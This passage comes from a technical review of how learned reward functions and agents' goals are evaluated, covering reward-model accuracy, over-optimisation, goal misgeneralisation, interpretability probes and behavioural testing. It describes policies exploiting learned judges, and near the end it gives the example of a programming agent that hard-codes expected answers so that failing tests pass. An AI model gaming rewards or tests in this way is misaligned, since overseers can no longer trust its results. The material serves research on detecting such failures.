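where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to every reward multiplies both the top of the fraction and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), which cancels. The term is harmless for the same reason as the leftover −Φ(s₀) in potential shaping, since a language model doesn't choose its prompt.

It does matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to discard every answer below a fixed score. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. Such data doesn't support the conclusion that a poem with a score of 3 is better than a program with a score of 2.

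A perfect fit to people's choices doesn't show that the reward is the intended one either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers judges who don't pay full attention to each answer and fall back on defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats. Suppose answer A is better by 0.5, but a hurried judge gives answer B an extra 1 for its format. The judge then picks B 62 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these choices exactly by adding the format bonus to its scores. It fails to fit only when preferences are circular, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Held-out accuracy can't reveal the format bonus, because the judges who labelled the test pairs have the same habit.

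A reward model with 100 per cent accuracy on every possible pair of answers would always identify the best answer to each prompt. But this accuracy doesn't measure whether the model is right about how much better one answer is than another, so the model could still rank policies wrongly when they spread their probability over many answers.

### Two ways to compute a score

An explicit reward model works on the hidden representation, the list of numbers that the network produces after reading the prompt and the answer. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. An implicit reward model has no such extra part. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by solving the formula for the optimal policy for r:

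r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so one can drop it. The remaining score measures how much more probable training has made an answer. Developers can then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model's own probabilities to the pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward has an equivalent of this form that differs from it only by a term depending on the prompt. In principle, then, the implicit form can express everything that a model can learn from the comparisons.

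In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two forms learn the same thing in practice. They trained both from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the two differed only in how they computed the score.

Razin and colleagues ran a controlled test in which the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and marked the agreeing answers as preferred. After training, they replaced the answers with paraphrases. They repeated the test with four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

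They also ran larger tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat answers, and others on RewardMATH, a collection of solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and disagreement | Same answers, new prompts | 100 | 100 |
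| | Paraphrased answers, new prompts | 100 | 1.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Answers paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

An accuracy of 1.9 per cent is much worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned to prefer agreement when it used the original words, but disagreement in almost any other wording. The RewardMATH results are the most worrying for anyone who relies on held-out accuracy, because the two forms were equally accurate on held-out pairs, yet on mathematics problems from a different source one was nearly perfect and the other was little better than chance. With UltraFeedback, an ordinary test would already have shown that the explicit form was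 better.

### Why the wording matters

Razin and colleagues traced the difference to how a single training step affects answers outside the training set. Suppose each answer is one token, the unit of text a language model handles, and "Yes" is preferred to "No" in a training pair.

In an explicit model, the step changes the score of another answer, such as "Sure", in proportion to

h(Sure) · [h(Yes) − h(No)],

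where h is the hidden representation and the dot multiplies two lists number by number and adds the products. If the language model represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", the score of "Sure" rises too. The explicit model can therefore carry the lesson over to words it has not met in training.

In an implicit model, the step makes "Yes" more probable and "No" less probable. If the hidden representations stay fixed, the probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" can change only because all probabilities must add up to 1. They change by the same factor, so the two words keep equal rewards. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model trained on one-token answers has an accuracy of exactly 50 per cent on pairs of new tokens, however good its representations are.

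Accuracy can fall below 50 per cent when answers are longer. Two words with similar meanings often fit the same place in a sentence, so raising the probability of one can lower the probability of the other. Training that raises the probability of a word in the preferred answer can therefore reduce the reward for a paraphrase that uses a synonym. Lowering the probability of a word in the rejected answer can likewise increase the reward for a paraphrase of that answer.

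The proof assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed. The experiments let them change, and the results still followed the predicted pattern. Razin and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is much easier to check than to find. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but it never produced a correct route.

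This is good evidence that how a model computes its score can determine how it handles unfamiliar text. Two models that fit the same pairs equally well may follow different rules, as the reward network in Michaud and colleagues' grid did when someone erased the goal block by hand. But the experiment doesn't show that the explicit form is the correct structure. The explicit models handled paraphrases well because their representations happened to put similar meanings close together, and nobody knows whether they reached their scores as a person would. After training on chat, they were also ten points less accurate than the implicit models on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues don't explain why.

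### Moving from one set of judges to another

Changing the source of the comparisons can reduce accuracy even when the model's form stays the same. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to capture the same quality (helpfulness or harmlessness). The next table shows the percentage accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when trained on each helpfulness dataset's own labels.

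| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scores best on familiar data, but on Anthropic Helpful it is right only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

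The study mainly examines weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. This simulates a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than they are. Le and colleagues trained a small teacher on half of each dataset, had it label the other half, and trained the 8-billion-parameter student on those labels. With HelpSteer3 and the Llama models, the student scored 75.7 per cent on familiar data and the teacher scored 74.0, but both did poorly on Anthropic Helpful, scoring 54.4 and 53.0 respectively.

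The weak teacher's labeling mistakes explain little of the lost accuracy. Across all the unfamiliar datasets, students trained in this simple way were 6.37 points less accurate than the same large model trained directly on the target dataset. When the large model learned from the source dataset's own labels instead of the teacher's, the gap was still 5.22 points, so the teacher's mistakes account for only 1.15 points.

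Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls the student's hidden representations towards that dataset's peculiarities. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises moving those representations away from the original language model's. It cut the part of the gap due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but it did not help everywhere. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

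Some of the 5.22 points may come from differences between the datasets rather than from error. The preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. UltraFeedback takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings, while the other two use human judges. If the judges behind two datasets want different things, no single reward can agree fully with both. A reward model could then learn one set of judges' preferences quite well and still score low on the other dataset. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate such differences from error.

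### Low error and high regret

A fixed test set is also weak because training a policy on the reward model changes the answers the model must score. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied how much a low average error on the data can guarantee about the resulting policy. They divide the error by the range of the true reward so that the reward's scale doesn't matter.

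They proved that if the data give some weight to every state and action, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward with no more than that error to lead to high regret.

Suppose that, for one prompt, 999 of every 1,000 answers in the data are good, with a true reward of 1, and the other is harmful, with a true reward of 0. A learned reward that gives 1 to the good answers and 1.1 to the harmful one has an average error of only 0.0011, but the optimal policy under it always gives the harmful answer. The mistake would also barely lower held-out accuracy, because only about one random pair in 500 compares a harmful answer with a good one.

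An average error below 0.001 would rule out this failure, which requires the learned reward to be wrong by at least 1 on an answer with a weight of at least 0.001. In general, the error must be smaller than the weight of the rarest answer that could do harm. That is achievable in a small grid, but no reward model will ever be accurate enough for a 200-token answer in which each token had an even chance of appearing, because such an answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

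Fluri and colleagues also showed that similar failures remain possible when training penalises departures from the reference model. If β is 0.1 in the example and the reference model gives the harmful answer one time in 1,000, the penalty limits the damage from a reward of 1.1, and the optimal policy gives that answer only 0.27 per cent of the time. A reward of 2.15 raises this to 99 per cent, although the average error is still only about 0.002. If the reference model gives the harmful answer one time in a million, a reward of 2.84 is enough to reach 99 per cent, with an average error of less than 0.000003.

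These worst cases concern policies that are fully optimal for the learned reward, whereas actual training improves a policy gradually, using answers the policy already gives. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in a simplified model that the reward model's mistakes about answers that are improbable at the start barely affect the policy. This guarantee weakens as training goes on, because the starting probability below which it applies shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

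Training on a wrong reward can even produce a better policy than training on the true one. In the simplest version of their model, an answer's raw score in the policy grows at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 1 per cent and a reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 50 per cent and 0.6, and all others have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.31, so the mediocre answer's score grows at 0.145 and the best answer's at 0.0069. The policy first shifts quickly towards the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, its score falls and the best answer's grows faster, at 0.0099.

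The harm a mistake does therefore depends on where the policy starts and how it learns, and neither function identity nor held-out accuracy accounts for either. Shang and colleagues propose versions of accuracy that weight each misranked pair by the harm it would do in training. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

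### When the learned reward keeps rising

Over-optimisation is training that keeps increasing the learned reward while the true result gets worse. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found the pattern in a wide range of simulated environments and proposed a rule for stopping training before the decline begins.

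Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, observed it in language models that write short stories. Their reference was a judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of stories that Reddit readers had ranked by votes. Its verdicts matched the votes on 79 per cent of new pairs. The reference then labelled data for smaller judges, which served as the learned rewards. Some of these gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a small judge picked one, and the policy became more likely to write stories like it.

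Raychev and colleagues rated the policy at regular intervals with Elo, the rating system used in chess. In one run, the policy and a reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the reference fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so ratings can be compared only within each one. These changes imply that the policy's own judge would prefer the later policy's story about 72 per cent of the time, while the reference would prefer the earlier policy's story about 85 per cent of the time. The reference rating was erratic, dropping by 76 points in the last ten steps alone.

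Held-out accuracy poorly predicted which judge would train the better policy. Judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict trained policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent. Raychev and colleagues note that two judges with equal error rates can push a policy in different directions if they are wrong about different pairs. They don't claim to have shown that this caused the reversal, and the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained.

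The reference is itself a learned reward, so the fall in its rating does not prove that the stories got worse. One result suggests that the policies could exploit the reference too. With a policy and a verdict-only judge of 4 billion parameters each, 94 per cent of the policy's stories began with the same line when its reference rating was highest. Another large language model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from policies trained with verdict-only judges 42 times, which is too close to half to show which were better. The study clearly shows that two learned judges can disagree more as a policy trains, but it gives weaker evidence about what human readers would think.

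### A reward that stayed accurate

In mathematics, an answer key can replace the learned reference. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used one to check a reward throughout training. Their reward is the probability that a 26-billion-parameter model assigns to an answer being correct. They adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, then kept the reward fixed. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on this reward for 100 steps without access to the answer key.

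A reward is calibrated if, for instance, 80 per cent of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the average gap between the reward's probabilities and the actual success rates over the 25,600 answers the policy gave during training. The gap was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a reward whose probabilities came from an ordinary language model of similar size. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true success rate throughout training, so the policy was not finding wrong answers that the reward overrated.

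The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent. Using the answer key as the reward gave 76.9 per cent, and a random reward gave 72.8.

Calibration also fixes the constant that Bradley–Terry data leave undetermined for each prompt. A probability of 0.8 means the same for every problem, so one can compare the scores of answers to different prompts. But calibration isn't enough to make a reward useful, because a model that gave every answer the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated, yet the policy couldn't learn from it which answers are better.

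The result doesn't show that calibration prevents over-optimisation. The less calibrated reward also avoided overrating the policy's answers, and the policy trained on it scored 75.5 per cent, too close to the other policy's 76.8 per cent to distinguish them from a single run. The reward model was about 15 times the size of the policy. Training was also short, and in the story-writing run the decline began only after step 320, although steps in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

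Agnihotri and Kapoor found the limits of their reward by testing it on different kinds of problems. When they trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17 per cent of answers were correct. The policy still improved to 74.1 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent when it was trained with the answer key. The adjustment made on mathematics also transferred badly to computer code, where the calibration error was 0.142. Using a further 100 labelled code answers reduced the error to 0.090.

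### Making accuracy a stricter test

Accuracy is a closer measure of behavioural equivalence when the test pairs come from policies trained on the reward. Evaluators can sample pairs of answers at several stages of training, have people label them without seeing the reward model's scores, and report accuracy for each stage. A fall in accuracy as training continues would be a direct sign of over-optimisation. Evaluators need to plan for this measurement in advance. Raychev and colleagues could not calculate it afterwards because their records didn't identify the individual answers.

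Evaluators should also repeat the test with new policies. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that learned rewards can fail when reused to train a new policy from scratch. The AIRL rewards failed this way in the maze. A test on a single policy's answers can miss this failure, just as tests on an expert's route missed Mirage.

Testing for function identity requires cases where the evaluator knows how the true reward should change. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning and style matters little, the score should hardly change. Checking the size of the change is stricter than checking which answer scores higher, since a score may change a great deal before any ranking does. To compare two reward models this way, an evaluator can subtract each model's average score for the prompt and then put both on the same scale, as STARC does. Pairs where the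 better answer has a less familiar format would help separate quality from a format bonus, if careful judges label them. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would fix the per-prompt constant that ordinary pairs, which share a prompt, leave undetermined.

Tests for internal identity must examine the grounds for a verdict as well as the verdict itself. Some judges write assessments of each answer on several criteria before choosing a winner, and an evaluator can check those assessments separately. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when training rewarded such a judge only for its final choice, the reward for correct verdicts kept growing while agreement on the individual criteria collapsed. Measuring only held-out accuracy would have missed the collapse. Even correct assessments are limited evidence of internal identity, because a judge can write a sound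 explanation that played no part in its choice.

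## Behavioural tests and inspection of agents' internals

A reward function can be right on every transition and still produce an agent with the wrong goal. An agent's goal here means the reward function that best explains its choices, which may differ from the one used to train it. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more probable. The policy usually receives only observations, such as a picture of a maze, and after training it may run without any reward. The agent's goal therefore depends on how training changed the policy's network.

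The difference between the intended goal and the learned one stays hidden as long as both lead to the same actions. This is partial identifiability again, except that the training algorithm now selects one of the many goals that would earn full reward in training, perhaps simply because it is easy to learn. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal there. If the agent instead acts incompetently, they call it a capability failure.

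### A coin at the end of every level

In the computer game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still went skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

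The training reward was the intended one, so its EPIC or STARC distance from the true reward would have been zero. The problem was that every training level had the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably.

Agents in other games also learned wrong goals. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this goal was wrong is debatable, because nothing in the training data showed whether colour or shape mattered. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful it went out of its way to collect more than it could use.

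Langosco and colleagues also studied the critic, a network that estimates future return and guides the policy's training. They compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. The critic's estimates and the policy's behaviour therefore indicated different goals, although the two were trained together on the same reward, so anyone looking for the goal inside such a system has to decide which part to examine.

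Their formal definition compares two explanations of a run τ. One is that an agent pursued some reward R, and the other is that a device followed a fixed rule d with no goal. Averaging over the possible rewards and rules gives

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d),

where η says how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. A policy misgeneralises if its reward in the new environment is low but p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device. In a grid, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that runs towards the goal's old position came from an agent, and 0.07 for runs that mostly wandered at random. Those runs came from hand-written rules, however, and the sums become intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition never says how low "low" reward has to be.

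### Rare levels and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later reproduced the CoinRun result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) asked how much of an agent's success was luck. Their agent, trained with the coin always on the right, collected 59.1 per cent of randomly placed coins over 50,000 levels. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right collected 55.5 per cent. They attributed the difference to the agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. This may not explain the whole difference, since Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than it would have missed an invisible one.

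Armstrong and colleagues then let an algorithm observe 50 of the new levels without rewards. It produced two reward functions that both fitted the training data, one for touching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could pick the correct one after seeing an example image for each, and that choice supplied information that 200 million steps of training had not. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.7 per cent of the coins, while an agent trained on the average of the two rewards collected 65.4 per cent. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard to check.

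Including a few training levels that separate the two goals may not be enough to teach the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in one training maze out of 200, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.005 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore stop at this policy. If the cheese is always elsewhere after deployment, the same mouse may get a return of 0.

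Their remedy is to minimise the worst expected regret over all mazes instead of the average. An adversary picks the mazes where the current policy loses most, so a mouse that ignores the cheese soon trains only on mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. They proved that a policy within ε of the optimum on this measure loses at most ε under any mixture of the same mazes.

In the experiments, agents given ordinary training in the corner maze learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese outside the corner. With the adversarial methods, 1 per cent was enough for them to learn the right one. The best version calculated the highest possible return in each level exactly, and it worked in three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. In practice a program would have to estimate that return, and one method that did so performed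 worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. The approach also requires that the reward is correct in the rare levels and that the agent can train on them. It offers no protection in situations that nobody can generate before the agent is in use.

### Inside a maze-solving agent

Saying that such an agent "goes to the corner" may be too simple. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top right 5-by-5 area. The agent was tested with the cheese elsewhere, in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese branched off from the route to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted its choice 82 per cent of the time. The agent was more likely to go to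 the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same. It therefore seems to have had at least two goals, and the one it pursued depended on the layout.

The researchers then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. By eye, the researchers identified eleven channels whose activations followed the position of the cheese. To check this, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

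Mini and colleagues found that raising one of 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all eleven channels they had identified, so they concluded that they had not found the whole mechanism.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a goal can have an identifiable basis inside a network. It also shows how hard it would be to apply internal identity as a standard, because the cheese goal was spread over many channels and competed with another goal, leaving no single object to compare with the intended rule.

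### What past behaviour can predict

The case for internal identity rests on the limits of behavioural testing. In the CoinRun training levels, an agent that seeks coins and one that seeks the right-hand end can behave identically, and more tests on such levels will not distinguish them. More varied tests rule out more goals, but for any set of tests, some policies pass every test and still differ from one another in the first state outside the set. A capable agent might also behave well in a test because doing so serves some other goal. If behaviour cannot establish what an agent will do in new states, how it reaches its decisions may be the best remaining evidence.

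*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how strict this limit is under favourable assumptions. The agent is assumed to have a world model, a representation of causes and effects, and to always choose the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. The agent is also grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every action in the training environment. The observer knows what counts as utility and has unlimited data on each action's results in training.

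In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to a certain level. In the training data, 40 per cent of patients were already at that level. Among them, everyone who received treatment 1 recovered, as did half of those who received treatment 0.

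For those patients the second drug changes nothing, so they contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the advantage of treatment 1. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond at the new blood pressure. The agent's model might predict that all of them would recover with treatment 1 and none with treatment 0, or the reverse, so they contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. If Δ is the advantage of treatment 1 according to the agent's model, then

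0.2 − 0.6 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.2 + 0.6, or −0.4 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.8.

The range includes positive and negative values, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues proved that no method could narrow the range without further assumptions, because each end is the true value under some world model that fits all the data. The range depends on how common the new condition was in training. If 90 per cent of patients had already been at the new level, with the same recovery rates, Δ would lie between 0.35 and 0.55, and the observer could safely predict treatment 1.

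The next table shows how the range widens as the assumptions become more realistic.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest Δ | Highest Δ |
|---|---|---|
| The agent predicts training outcomes exactly | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Its predictions may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| It maximises its own measure of health, which is positive in at least 90 per cent of real recoveries | −0.64 | 0.82 |
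| Its own measure may be unrelated to recovery | −1 | 1 |

Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range of its possible decisions. But if the agent learns only that something will change, and the observer doesn't know how the agent will interpret this, the data don't rule out any decision.

These are limits on what the data alone can show, and an agent's training may make some world models much more likely than others. They also complicate the case for internal identity. In the first two rows the observer knows the agent's goal perfectly, and the uncertainty comes entirely from what the agent predicts. An inspector who found the intended goal inside a network would therefore also have to examine its world model to predict its behaviour.

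### One goal, many mechanisms

The main objection to requiring internal identity is that it can reject good systems. Different calculations can compute the same function, as when one person multiplies 15 by 6 directly and another adds 60 and 30. An agent that computes the shaped reward in the three-state chain has the same optimal policies as one that computes the original reward, whatever the dynamics, but it would still fail a comparison of inner workings.

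Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call this multiple realisability and argue that it defeats attempts to read goals from a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. But weights are poor evidence of what a network has learned, because reordering its units along with their weights often leaves its behaviour unchanged. Mini and colleagues instead read activations on known inputs, and could check their reading by changing those activations. Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment is therefore weak evidence against inspection in general.

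A stronger objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for something yellow in a maze where only the cheese is yellow. Nothing in the mouse represents cheese as such. The same mechanism would count as a goal of finding cheese in that maze and as a mistake in a maze with yellow flowers, so an inspector also has to know where the agent will be used.

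Rajcic and Søgaard criticise behavioural methods just as severely. One such method attributes a goal to an agent if assuming that it maximises a certain utility predicts its actions well. In a maze without cheese, however, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so random wandering fits that goal perfectly. Tests that all take place in the morning cannot distinguish the goal of entering room A from the goal of entering it before noon. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's strategy, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is only a matter of how well a model fits a system, not an objective, measurable property. They recommend observing agents in realistic simulations instead.

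In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour is not enough to determine what the agent values if it may also make planning errors. Suppose the robot in the hall always goes to room C. It may value C most and plan well, value A most and plan so badly that it always picks the worst room, or value nothing and follow a fixed rule, "go to C". All three explanations predict the same behaviour.

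A preference for short explanations doesn't help identify what an agent values. Adding a line or two to any program that reproduces the agent's behaviour turns it into a complete explanation. The added lines could state that the agent values nothing and simply runs that program, or that it values doing whatever the program does. These empty explanations are almost as short as any explanation can be. A realistic account of a person has to describe particular desires and particular mistakes, so it will probably be longer, and a preference for short explanations would then favour the wrong answer.

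Further assumptions can help decide between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, for example that people usually choose better when more is at stake. The designers of an artificial agent also know how they trained it, which makes some explanations far more likely than others. It would be surprising if training an agent to collect coins produced one that aims to avoid them but chooses actions that defeat that aim. Inspecting the network may also help if it calculates the value of outcomes in one place and chooses actions in another. The CoinRun agent's critic and policy disagreed, which suggests that this separation may be imperfect.

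Supporters of inspection can answer the objection about good systems by requiring only that the agent's decisions depend on the right features, such as the position of the coin, and not on the wrong ones, such as the wall. Many mechanisms would meet this requirement. Supporters would then give up internal identity as a standard of correctness but keep inspection as a source of evidence about untested states. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them.

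### Testing a language model by behaviour and by probing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used both methods on one agent. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, text maps of grids between 7 and 15 squares wide, some open and others mazes. On each grid, the model had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

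The model's behaviour was competent and mostly consistent. It made fewer optimal moves in larger grids and grids with more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. It also picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs without a door, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict a fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and its best guess at the goal's position was on average less than two squares away, but it recovered the walls poorly. After the model had written out its reasoning, this probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the accuracy of other probes that predicted the model's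 next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent. The reasoning seems to have replaced information about the map with information about the next step.

The two methods led to different conclusions about the model's mistakes. A move that looks wrong on the true map may be right on the map decoded from the model's activations. Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. The figures in the table are percentages.

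| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true map | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistaken moves were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. They may well be right, but the figure overstates the evidence, because two of the four moves are often optimal in open grids, so some mistakes would be optimal by chance even on an unrelated map. The true map also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map in every row but one, which suggests that the probe missed information the model was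 using.

The experiment also did not show that the model used the information the probe found. Changing one layer's activations at the positions the probes read did not alter the model's moves. Changing every layer at once did alter them, but only when the change was made at the text of the map or just before the chosen move. A successful probe shows that information is present, whereas the edits to the maze agent's channels showed that the network acted on it.

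### Looking inside reward models

A reward model is easier to inspect than an agent because it produces one number and takes no actions. In an early example, a 2020 grid experiment, Michaud and colleagues found that the learned reward made little use of the picture from before the move. This gave a reason to test the model on a grid with the goal block erased, an input that ordinary play would never have produced.

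*reward-lens*, a 2026 software library, supports similar work on language-model reward models. An explicit reward model suits this approach because its score is a weighted sum of numbers, and each layer of the network adds to those numbers. Apart from a final rescaling, an investigator can therefore split the gap between two answers' scores into a contribution from each layer. Suppose one answer scores 1 point higher, and 0.7 of that comes from a part of the network that responds to length. The investigator can then pad the lower-scoring answer with empty phrases and see whether its score overtakes the other's.

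Splitting a reward model into parts does not show what each part responds to. That takes experiments, such as swapping activations or rewriting answers. The split also can't show that the model weighs length and accuracy as people do, because people's weighting isn't written down anywhere to compare it with. Even a reward model that passed every inspection could still train an agent with a different goal. In CoinRun, the reward was one simple rule that anyone could read, and the agent still ran past the coin.

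### Studying the process through behaviour

Inspecting an agent's internals requires access to the network and a good deal of labour. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that behaviour reveals more than most tests look for. They criticise tests that record only outcomes. The sequence of actions would show differences between agents that achieve the same outcome. For example, two negotiators may win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Two programming agents may both make every test pass, one by fixing the bug and the other by hard-coding the expected answers for the failing cases.

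They express this in terms of identification. Let M be the score a test gives, and let φ be a property the tester cares about, such as honesty or robustness. If two policies have the same M but a different φ, the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test adds a further measurement of the agent's actions, B, that differs whenever φ does. For the programming agents, B might be the size and structure of the edits. For a shopping agent, it might be how much its recommendations change when someone alters the product ratings.

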